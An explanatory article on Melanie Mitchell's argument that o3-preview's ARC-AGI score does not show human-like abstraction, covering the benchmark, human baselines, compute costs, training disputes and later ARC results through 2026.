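# Melanie Mitchell on o3's ARC-AGI score: search versus human-like abstraction

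## The ARC test and o3's score in December 2024

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of 1,000 puzzles on small coloured grids. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to test abstract reasoning in both people and machines. AI systems did badly on it for five years. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Researchers now call that model o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a different model.

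The next day Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published a post titled *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* in her Substack newsletter. She called the result amazing but asked whether o3 had reached its answers through the kind of abstraction that Chollet built the test to measure, or by using an enormous amount of computation on each puzzle.

### One puzzle, and how a language model receives it

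An ARC task consists of a few example pairs of grids, usually about three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input grid, determining the output grid's height and width as well as its contents. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer with a single wrong cell scores zero.

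In task 007bbfb7, for example, one of the pairs looks like this, with 0 for the background and 7 for a colour (the gaps in the output are only there to help the eye):

```
input       output

0 7 7       0 0 0   0 7 7   0 7 7
7 7 7       0 0 0   7 7 7   7 7 7
0 7 7       0 0 0   0 7 7   0 7 7

            0 7 7   0 7 7   0 7 7
            7 7 7   7 7 7   7 7 7
            0 7 7   0 7 7   0 7 7

            0 0 0   0 7 7   0 7 7
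            0 0 0   7 7 7   7 7 7
            0 0 0   0 7 7   0 7 7
```

The output is a 3×3 arrangement of blocks, one for each cell of the input. A block holds a copy of the whole input if its cell is coloured and stays empty if its cell is background. Another pair in the task follows the same rule with a different shape in colour 6.

People see such grids as pictures, but language models usually get them as text. In *arc agi mini docs geom only*, a data set that spells ARC tasks out for language models, the input above is a single line of characters that lists 0,7,7, then 7,7,7, then 0,7,7. Nearly all ARC evaluations encode colours as digits in this way, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote. The digits are arbitrary labels, so colour 7 is not "more" than colour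 6. A system that reads digits can still sort or compare them, which someone looking at orange and pink squares would have no reason to do.

The text format also separates vertical neighbors. Cells that touch in the picture may be dozens of tokens apart in the string (a token is the chunk of text, often a few characters, that a language model reads or writes at one step). In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, tested how much this matters. He took 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller and earlier OpenAI model, had solved at the first try, and doubled every row and column without changing the rule. The model solved 8 of the enlarged tasks. He found that grid size hardly affects a puzzle's difficulty for people. ARC therefore partly measures a language model's ability to keep track of long strings of digits, and Bober-Irizar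 suspected that some of o3's gain came from that ability.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet presented the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues mainly that skill and intelligence are different. With enough practice data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system highly skilled at one task even if it is useless at everything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. This is why every ARC task is unique and comes with so few examples, and why the evaluation tasks are meant to be new to both the system and its developers.

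Comparing people with machines also requires a common starting point. Chollet restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions that humans appear to have innately. He listed four kinds:

- objects: neighbouring cells or cells of one colour form a thing, which persists when noise or another object covers part of it, and which can affect other things by touching them;
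- goals: a pair of grids can be read as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way round obstacles;
- number: counting, comparing, sorting by size, adding and subtracting, with quantities below about ten;
- elementary geometry: lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside, copying.

The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world.

Chollet acknowledged that no one had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and that exactly what humans know innately was an open research problem, which it still is. He also acknowledged that the tasks might overlap enough for some unintelligent shortcut to work, and he planned public competitions partly to reveal such shortcuts.

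### The four sets of tasks and the human scores

Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 tasks, 400 as a training set and 400 as a harder public evaluation set. He held back the other 200, which are now split into a private set and a semi-private set of 100 each. Competition entries run on the private set, on machines without an internet connection. The semi-private set dates from mid-2024 and is for commercial models. These run on their owners' servers, so testing them means sending the puzzles to the companies, and the organisers did not want to expose the private set in that way.

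For an early estimate of human ability, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, gave people only 40 tasks from the easier training set, and the average participant solved about 80% of them. In her post, Mitchell gives a human average of about 85%, an estimate also based on parts of that set.

A much larger study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), found lower human scores. It recruited 1,729 people online and covered all 800 public tasks. With three attempts per task, participants averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the public evaluation set. With the two attempts that the ARC competition allows, the evaluation average was 60.2%. Many participants dropped out early, so the three-attempt evaluation average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how one counts their missing answers.

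Scores varied widely around that average. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person. There is no comparable measurement for the hidden private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) on the test's successor, reports only that two people tried them at the start and scored 97% and 98%. "Human level" on ARC can therefore mean anything from about 60% to 98%, depending on whether the human is an average online worker or a strong solver who is trying hard.

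### The competitions and the grand prize

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with brute-force program search. Such a program tries combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fits the examples. Chollet and colleagues later pooled all the entries from that year and found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly with variations on this method. They concluded that exhaustive search might solve nearly half of the test without the kind of abstraction they cared about. A score below 50% was therefore weak evidence of abstract reasoning well before o3. The search programs of 2020 failed on the other half, but that does not prove that better ones would fail too.

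By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%. In June, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with a grand prize of $600,000 for a program that solved 85% of the private set. The program had to finish within 12 hours on the competition's own servers, with a single P100 graphics processor (a modest one by then) and no internet access, and its developers had to publish the code. In ARC Prize's *day 1 update*, the organisers defended the tight limit on computing as a way to reward efficiency.

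A team called MindsAI had the best score of 2024, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it did not release its code. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody reached 85% in 2024 or in 2025, when the competition moved to a harder set of puzzles.

OpenAI's model could not compete because it ran only on OpenAI's servers, which a machine without internet access cannot reach, and because OpenAI does not publish the code of such models. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the competition, instead scored it for a separate public leaderboard, which allows internet access and offers no prize money. Entries there must cost less than $10,000 to run.

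### How o3-preview produced an answer

Models such as o3 and its predecessor o1 write a chain of thought before they answer, working towards the solution in steps that each become part of the input for the next. This takes test-time compute, which is computation used while solving a problem rather than during training. Mitchell contrasts these models with a neural network that recognises handwritten characters, which takes a lot of computation to train but then classifies a new character almost instantly. A reasoning model also takes a lot of computation to train, and then needs a good deal of additional computation for every problem.

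Asking a model the same question many times uses even more computation. Each independent attempt is called a sample. As Mitchell understood the procedure, OpenAI gave o3 the same prompt repeatedly and submitted the most common grid, chosen by majority vote.

Voting can make an occasional success reliable if the model's mistakes vary. If a model finds the right grid in 30% of its samples and its mistakes are scattered over many different wrong grids, there is a 42% chance that the right grid appears at most once among six samples, too seldom to stand out. Among 1,024 samples, it appears about 307 times and easily gets the most votes. But if the model tends to make the same mistake every time, that mistake gets the most votes, and more samples only make that result more certain.

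### The scores

Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The token counts below are averages per task, over all samples.

| Set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 |
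| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million |

On the semi-private set, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both compute settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts of about the same length.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of the older kind, had scored about 5%. o3-preview's lead over the competition entries, which scored about 55%, is harder to judge. Those entries ran on the private set under strict computing limits, while o3-preview ran on the semi-private set without those limits and had trained on 300 of the 400 public training tasks. ARC Prize also noted that a large ensemble of the low-compute competition programs could reach 81% on the private set. OpenAI's own models did improve from 5% to 75.7%, but o3-preview's advance over everything else that existed in December 2024 was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

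Only the public evaluation set allows a comparison with people on the same puzzles. o3-preview scored 82.8% and 91.5% on it, well above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues measured for people with two attempts. But those puzzles had been online since 2019, so the semi-private scores are the safer guide to how well the model could solve new ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 did worse than o3-preview on the semi-private set, scoring 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

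### What the run cost

Published estimates of the run's cost differ. ARC Prize's figures are retail estimates that depend on an assumed price per token, because o3-preview never went on sale. Mitchell's post, from the day after the announcement, gives $20 per task for six samples and several thousand dollars for 1,024. At the time, ARC Prize gave no price for the larger run and said only that it used roughly 172 times as much computation. In 2025 it switched to the much higher price of another model, o1-pro, and Chollet and colleagues estimated about $200 and $20,000 per task for the two settings. ARC Prize recalculated in December 2025 using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, and now lists $26 and $4,560 for the semi-private set.

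Mitchell also wrote that the high-compute evaluation had cost over $1 million, "a lot of money to solve 100 little puzzles". That total is too high for 100 puzzles. Her figure of $20 per task, multiplied by 172, gives about $344,000 for the semi-private set, and the prices now listed give $456,000. Her total is consistent with the semi-private and public sets together, 500 tasks that come to about $1.2 million at current prices. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) made a similar estimate on the day of the announcement, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. At the time, ARC Prize listed $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public set, which he multiplied by 172 to get $1,148,444.

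The error makes little difference to Mitchell's point about scale. Even at the lowest of these prices, the high-compute setting cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

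## Mitchell's case: a high score does not show human-like abstraction

Mitchell likes ARC as a challenge for AI, and *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* begins with her reasons. She takes three assumptions from Chollet's 2019 paper that, in her view, make the test interesting and useful:

- a solver should need little or no training on ARC itself, because core knowledge is enough;
- the one to four examples in each task should be enough to work out the rule;
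- a solver should use as little computation as possible on a new task.

She is more tentative about computation, which she says Chollet "also mentions" and which seems important to her. The post does not explain why the assumptions matter so much, but the reason follows from Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Someone who has never seen ARC, looks at three pairs of grids and soon draws the right answer has probably understood the rule, because they had few other ways to find the answer. A system with thousands of practice puzzles, or with time to try thousands of answers, has other ways to find it.

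### Which assumptions the 2024 winners and o3 broke

The winners of the 2024 competition all used a large language model. Some teams enlarged the ARC training set with rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of its puzzles and trained a model on the result, which broke the assumption about training. Some made altered copies of a task's few examples while solving it and trained the model on those, so it no longer worked from a handful of examples. Teams also had a model generate many candidate answers, either as grids or as short programs that produce grids, and chose the best two by voting or other means. In Mitchell's view, generating the candidates and the altered copies broke the assumption about computation.

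Mitchell was surprised that such methods did so well, and "a bit disappointed". She suggested calling the results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that large amounts of data and computation work better than built-in knowledge. Her complaint about computation is the weakest of the three, because the competition allowed only about seven minutes per task on one modest processor, far less computation than o3-preview used.

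o3-preview's training on 300 public ARC tasks goes against the assumption about training, though Mitchell does not press the point and only asks in a footnote whether the model could have done as well without them. As far as she could tell, OpenAI had not used altered copies of puzzles or examples. If so, the model worked out each rule from the few examples it received, and in that respect it came closer than the competition winners to what she liked about ARC. The one assumption she says outright that o3 violated is the one about computation.

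### Where four systems spend their computation

Mitchell's contrast between reasoning models and a handwriting recogniser is part of a comparison of four systems:

| System | Computation in training | Computation per problem |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network that recognises handwritten characters | A lot | Very little |
| Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | None | A huge amount |
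| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | A lot | A fair amount |
| o1 and o3 | A lot | A fair amount |

Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves, scored the resulting positions with a formula people had written, and chose the sequence of moves that led to the best one. AlphaGo also looked ahead, but used neural networks trained through self-play to predict which sequences were worth exploring.

Mitchell does not conclude that o3 runs a search algorithm, even though the table puts it next to AlphaGo, which does. Her answer to how o3 solved the puzzles is "we don't know." She quotes Chollet, who guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who guessed that it may simply be one language model writing text. She is not sure which of them is right.

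Her wording elsewhere in the post is less neutral and fits Chollet's guess better than Lambert's. She writes that while o1 and o3 work on an answer, they use a reward model, a separate model that scores chains of thought. In a footnote, she calls the word "model" a misnomer for o3. Her main argument does not depend on how o3 produced its abstractions, because it concerns what the system can do with them.

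### "Brute force" and heuristic search

Mitchell had written on Bluesky that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". In the newsletter she explains that she meant the 1,024 samples per task in the high-compute setting, and she corrects the term. A brute-force program tries possibilities without any guide to which are promising, whereas o3's samples come from a trained language model that generates chains of thought in what she calls an "intelligent" way. She therefore prefers "heuristic search", in which a neural network guides the exploration by proposing or judging chains of thought.

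Simple arithmetic supports the correction. A 10×10 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways, so 1,024 blind guesses would almost certainly all be wrong. Going from six samples per task to 1,024 added only about 12 percentage points to o3-preview's score, so the extra samples Mitchell objected to account for a small part of the result. But each sample was very long, so o3-preview could have tried and rejected many possible rules within a single chain of thought.

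### Her main question

Mitchell separates o3's cost from what she calls "an even more pressing question", which is whether o3, or any of the other winning programs, solves the puzzles with the kind of abstraction and reasoning that ARC was meant to measure. A version of o3 that cost a few cents per puzzle would meet her objection about computation but leave this question open. Conversely, an expensive system could have human-like concepts but apply them slowly.

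Mitchell argues that a major purpose of abstraction is to generalise, because people use concepts they already have to recognise new situations quickly and flexibly. The puzzle at the top of her post depends on shape invariance, the idea that a shape can remain the same kind of shape while other things about it change. A system that has this concept should recognise it just as easily in similar puzzles and in quite different settings. But ARC's scoring checks only whether the output grid is correct, and more than one rule can produce the same grid. A system could therefore score highly either because it has the right concepts or because it has found other patterns that work on ARC.

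Mitchell gives a medical example of this in *Jagged Intelligence*, her 2026 essay for The Yale Review. A neural network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. But it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared often in the photographs of malignant lesions and not in those of benign ones.

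Mitchell told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that how much this matters depends on the use. Nobody knows which statistical associations Google's protein structure prediction program, AlphaFold, relies on, but they seem to work. She wants AI to get the right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust it, including in areas where no one can easily check the answer.

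Mitchell says only that a correct answer does not show that o3 has abstractions, and she does not claim that it lacks them.

### The Breakout example

Her evidence that the worry is realistic comes from Breakout, an Atari video game in which the player slides a paddle sideways to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. DeepMind had trained a neural network that scored very highly on it. When other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the network did much worse. Mitchell infers that it had learned which action to take for particular arrangements of pixels, without ever learning the concepts of paddle, ball and brick.

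Mitchell does not name the researchers, but her description fits an experiment by Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, although they mainly tested A3C, a later DeepMind method than the one that first became known for playing Atari games. They trained systems on standard Breakout and then tested them, without further training, on variants that included a shifted paddle. Their own system, which learned how objects affect one another, transferred better than A3C. However, it did not have to find the objects in the pixels, because the researchers assumed that a separate vision system would supply them. The comparison supports Mitchell's view that concepts such as "paddle" help a player generalise, but it does not show that a network could have learned those concepts from the screen.

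The example shows that a system can score very highly with none of the relevant concepts, but it is weaker evidence about o3-preview. The Breakout network was trained and tested on the same game, so it faced nothing new until someone moved the paddle. In contrast, o3-preview solved most of the semi-private ARC tasks, which were unpublished and meant to differ from one another. A fixed set of learned responses could not do that. If o3-preview had a comparable weakness, it was probably in the kind of rule it tended to find, such as a rule about digits that happens to work on ARC grids. Changing the format or subject matter would expose this weakness.

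Bober-Irizar's experiment is a closer match. It enlarged the grids of puzzles that o1-mini had already solved, and o1-mini then failed most of them. But o1-mini may have had the right rule each time and lost its place in the longer string of digits, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence.

### The tests she asked for

Mitchell thought that further work could answer her question at least in part. Between them, her question about o3 and her proposals for future benchmarks call for five kinds of evidence:

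- variants of a task, to see whether a system that solves a puzzle also solves altered versions of it;
- variants of a concept, meaning different puzzles built around one idea, as in her group's earlier test ConceptARC;
- other domains, where the same concept appears outside ARC's grids;
- the system's internal workings;
- its own explanations, to see whether it describes its reasoning in terms of the concepts that ARC is supposed to test.

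She had already tested older models on task variants. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, she describes a study with Martha Lewis of letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, had reportedly matched or beaten people on several sets of analogy problems, including this one. Lewis and Mitchell changed the puzzles to use a made-up alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Such variants can therefore reveal a difference between people and models that the original scores did not show, but these results do not predict how o3 would do.

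Looking inside the system would be the most direct approach, but also the hardest. In Quanta Magazine's podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says she does not think anybody has worked out how to do it properly yet. Outsiders could not try it with o3-preview because OpenAI never released the model. A model's written explanations are easier to collect, but they may not reflect how it reached its answer. In her keynote, Mitchell calls a stated rule only a first approximation to the mechanism, useful only to the extent that it matches what the system did. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, later collected such rules for ConceptARC puzzles in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025).

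### Her proposals for a better benchmark

Mitchell's post also says that a successor to ARC should have a larger private test set, because 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions. If we treat the semi-private tasks as a random sample of similar puzzles, a score of 87.5% on 100 of them is compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 93%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the jump from GPT-4o's 5%, but it matters for finer claims, such as whether o3-preview's true success rate was above the 85% required for the grand prize.

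She also wanted stricter limits on running time and cost, or separate categories for different amounts of computation. She wanted the benchmark to measure separately several levels of generalisation that one overall percentage does not distinguish: to variations on a task, to variations on a concept, and to the same concept in other domains and in situations of varying complexity.

Chollet was already planning ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles that would expose the limits of current systems. In her list, Mitchell asked for more breadth and tighter controls, but not for harder puzzles. She also warned of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. That problem applies to harder puzzles too.

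### What she has said since

Mitchell returned to o3 in her NeurIPS keynote, where she put the cost at close to $5,000 per task and asked again whether the model had captured human-like abstraction. She placed the question in a longer history of misleading tests that includes Clever Hans, a horse in Germany. In 1904 experts accepted that Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out correct answers even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer, which showed that he was reading people's expressions. Mitchell wants AI researchers to run similar controls, and concluded that "rather than harder benchmarks, we need more rigorous evaluation methods". She also stressed that a low score can hide an ability when an unrelated part of the task gets in the way.

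In March 2026 Mitchell talked to the writer Benjamin Riley for *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026). His introduction mentions, without naming it, an AI test that both of them used to like and now have mixed feelings about. She told him that dealing with novelty takes something like a model of the world, with analogy as a large part of it, and that she did not think large language models had that capacity yet.

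She was more cautious that summer on the Quanta podcast, where Breakout came up but ARC did not. The mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded her that five years earlier she had told him about the paddle as a sign that AI systems could not transfer their skill. He asked whether that was still true, now that an AI system had solved an open mathematics problem by combining two different parts of the field. Mitchell replied that the Breakout player "was not a large language model". She said today's models train on so much data that in some sense they do not have to transfer anything, and she did not know how to apply the idea of transfer to them, especially in mathematics. Outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot easily tell whether a problem is new to a model. Newly written variants avoid part of this difficulty because no model can have trained on them, though a model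 may have trained on many similar puzzles.

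## The replies: whether o3 searched, and whether cost and training matter

Mitchell's post quotes Chollet's report on o3, which ARC Prize had published the day before, on 20 December 2024. Chollet was therefore not replying to her, and neither were the researchers who disagreed with his explanation of how o3 achieved its result. Her complaints about computation and training are easier to judge from later tests, in which ARC Prize scored the released o3 and then much cheaper models.

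### Chollet's account: a search for programs written in words

In his report for ARC Prize, Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and denied that its scores came merely from brute force. He thinks of an ordinary language model, such as GPT-4o, as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt calls up the program that fits it best, and the model applies that program to the input. With enough training data, this can produce any level of skill at familiar tasks, but it fails when no stored program fits. He argued that this is why GPT-4o scored only 5% on ARC, while simple program search had scored far higher years earlier.

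An unfamiliar task requires a second ability, combining known pieces into a new program. Chollet argued that o3 has this ability and that its chain of thought is the program. For the puzzle with the 3×3 blocks, the program might go through each cell of the input, copy the whole grid into the matching block if the cell is coloured, and leave the block empty otherwise. This sequence can be new to the model as long as it has learned each step.

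Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought to find a good program, while a second model judges which chains look promising. The system would follow those and back out of the others, perhaps much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. He said outsiders could only speculate about the details, but later in the same report he wrote as if the search were established.

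He also named two limits that separate o3 from the kind of program search he had long recommended:

- Nothing runs the programs. A computer can execute a rule written in Python on the example grids and see at once whether the outputs match. A rule written in English needs a model to interpret it and a model to judge it, and that judgement may go wrong on unfamiliar material.
- The system cannot learn to write and judge such programs on its own, as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Chollet believed that it relied on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled.

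The second limit now looks less basic than the first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to write long chains of thought without human-written examples of reasoning. This shows that a reasoning model can do without such examples, though it does not reveal how OpenAI trained o3.

Chollet did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI). It still failed some very easy tasks, which he took as a sign of "fundamental differences with human intelligence". Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find straightforward. ARC Prize released o3's answers so that others could look for a pattern. Chollet also expected o3 to score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person with no training to score over 95%. He would consider AGI achieved when people can no longer devise tasks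 that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Chollet and Mitchell are closer than his remark about brute force suggests. Her corrected term, heuristic search, nearly summarizes his account. They differ over what success on new puzzles shows. Chollet takes it as evidence that o3 can adapt to novelty, whereas Mitchell wants to know which concepts o3 used, since a newly assembled program can still rely on the wrong ones.

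### The other account: one language model and no search procedure

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on the day of the announcement that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from more of this training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Nathan Lambert had argued earlier that month that o1 writes a single long chain of thought. Denny Zhou, who works on reasoning at Google DeepMind, made the general point that a language model can produce its reasoning one token after another, without searching over alternatives.

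McAleese's statement deserves the most weight because he worked at OpenAI, whereas Lambert, Zhou and Chollet were outsiders. But his statement was only a short public post, and OpenAI has not published a technical description of o3-preview.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search", which can refer to three different things:

- a separate procedure that keeps several unfinished chains of thought, has a model score them and extends the best;
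- a single chain in which the model writes down a rule, finds that it fails on the second example and tries another;
- many independent samples followed by a vote.

The dispute is only over whether o3 used a separate search procedure. A model without one can still try and reject rules as it writes, because reinforcement learning rewards chains of thought that catch their own mistakes. Taking 1,024 samples and choosing the most common answer is also a crude search, however the model produced each sample.

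If McAleese is right, o3's improvement over the GPT series came mainly from a different way of training a familiar kind of model, and Chollet was wrong to write that it "proves that architecture is everything". Mitchell's question remains open whether McAleese or Chollet is right.

### What the token counts show

ARC Prize's token totals allow a partial check of Chollet's account. Dividing each total by the number of tasks and the number of samples gives the average length of one sample:

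| Set | Total tokens | Tasks × samples | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 33.5 million | 100 × 6 | about 56,000 |
| Semi-private | 5.7 billion | 100 × 1,024 | about 56,000 |
| Public evaluation | 111 million | 400 × 6 | about 46,000 |
| Public evaluation | 9.5 billion | 400 × 1,024 | about 23,000 |

Samples on the semi-private set were equally long in both settings, so the increase from 6 samples to 1,024, a factor of 171, accounts for almost all of the 172-fold increase in computation that ARC Prize reported. Chollet had attributed the tens of millions of tokens per task to a search that explores an enormous number of paths and backtracks. Repeated sampling explains the token count just as well, so the count is not evidence of a search procedure.

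The public totals do not fit this pattern. If they are right, samples in the larger public run were half as long as those in the smaller run, for no obvious reason. The totals would fit if OpenAI had taken about 512 samples per public task, but ARC Prize lists 1,024 and does not explain the difference.

We also can't tell from the averages what happened inside a sample. ARC Prize lists 1.3 minutes per task for the six-sample run on the semi-private set. If the six samples ran side by side, each produced its 56,000 tokens at about 700 per second, which was very fast for a large model in 2024. Perhaps each sample contained several chains written in parallel, as a search procedure would produce. But OpenAI may instead have used very fast hardware, or ARC Prize may have averaged the time over tasks that ran simultaneously.

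### The dispute over training on ARC

OpenAI trained o3-preview on 300 of the public ARC puzzles, which some critics called cheating. Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had not fine-tuned the finished model for ARC.

Calling o3's training on the public examples "cheating" is too strong, because Chollet published the training set for developers to use, the competition teams trained on it too, and the semi-private tasks were not in it. But the critics had a point about the comparison with people, who do not study 300 solved examples before taking the test. Practice could teach a model the grid format and the kinds of rules ARC's designers like, even if no test puzzle repeats a training puzzle.

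Testing a version of o3-preview that had not been trained on the ARC puzzles would have shown how much training on them helped. ARC Prize wrote in its December report that it had not yet run this test.

### The released o3

OpenAI said that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not directly trained on ARC. It scored 41% and 53% on the semi-private set, well below o3-preview's scores. ARC Prize noted that the 53% run, at the medium reasoning setting, returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and that it counted the rest as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

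It is tempting to read the drop as the effect of removing the ARC puzzles, but the two models differed in other ways too:

- the released o3 could process images, while o3-preview handled only text;
- it had less test-time compute available;
- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses.

The released model had probably also seen some ARC material, because the public puzzles are widely available online. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of computation.

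At the high setting, the released o3 often timed out or gave no answer. It answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the tasks it answered tended to be easier. Across the runs, wrong answers generally used more tokens than right ones. A long chain of thought often meant the model was stuck, so token counts are a poor measure of the reasoning behind a correct answer.

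The same tests included ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize had launched in March 2025. It uses the same coloured grids but is harder, with more puzzles in which several rules interact or shapes stand for something else, as symbols in a legend do. The released o3, which had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium.

ARC Prize was also less sure by then how o3 worked. It observed that systems with a single chain of thought tended to level off at about 30% on ARC-AGI-1, well below the released o3. It suggested that o3 might use some improved form of sampling, but called this speculative.

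### What became of the cost objection

Mitchell's objection to the cost was sound for o3-preview, but later models cost far less per puzzle. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives scores and prices for a model DeepSeek released in July 2026, and its *Results* lists the leading models up to 20 November 2026. All scores below are for the semi-private sets.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
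|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 | – | – |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | – | – |
| Released o3, medium | 53% | – | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum effort | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | – | 95.8% | – |

DeepSeek's model scores slightly higher than o3-preview's best at roughly 1/200,000 of the price, and it costs far less than a human solver. Ten models on ARC Prize's list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so scores on it no longer distinguish the best models.

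These prices also indicate that a model can reach 89% without thousands of long attempts. Even at $0.20 per million tokens, two cents buys only 100,000 tokens, while o3-preview used 57 million per task in its high-compute setting. The model may still search by trying several rules within its chain of thought, and its success does not show that o3-preview worked the same way.

But cost per task leaves out what a model learned beforehand, and Chollet's definition of intelligence also includes how efficiently a system uses knowledge and experience. By that definition, a cheap model trained on many ARC-like puzzles could be less intelligent than an expensive one that has seen none. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes AI companies tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. It also cites the company Poetiq, which found that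 many models did significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, raises a related concern that models may be too familiar with the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's standard mapping of digits to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It had evidently learned the mapping from ARC material in its training data. Mitchell's first assumption requires the format to be new to the model, and here it was not, though this does not mean that the model had memorised answers to hidden puzzles. Her objection about training has therefore held up longer than her objection about cost.

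### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

In March 2026 ARC Prize introduced a third test, ARC-AGI-3, made up of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a way to win. The games still assume only core knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

The leading models started near zero, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got that score with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported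 a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A model can thus score low because it lacked its earlier history, even if it is able to work out the rules. Mitchell warned about this kind of hidden ability in her NeurIPS keynote.

The standard run cost $26,098 at maximum reasoning effort and $48,090 at medium effort, where Astra scored only 38.6%. More reasoning per move lowered the total cost because the model needed fewer moves. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. That looks much more like abstraction than the Breakout network's reactions to pixels, though a written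 rule is only indirect evidence of what drives a model's choices.

ARC Prize does not consider a near-perfect score proof of AGI because, as R&D World reports, the games are bounded and deterministic, unlike open-ended tasks.

### The grand prize of December 2026

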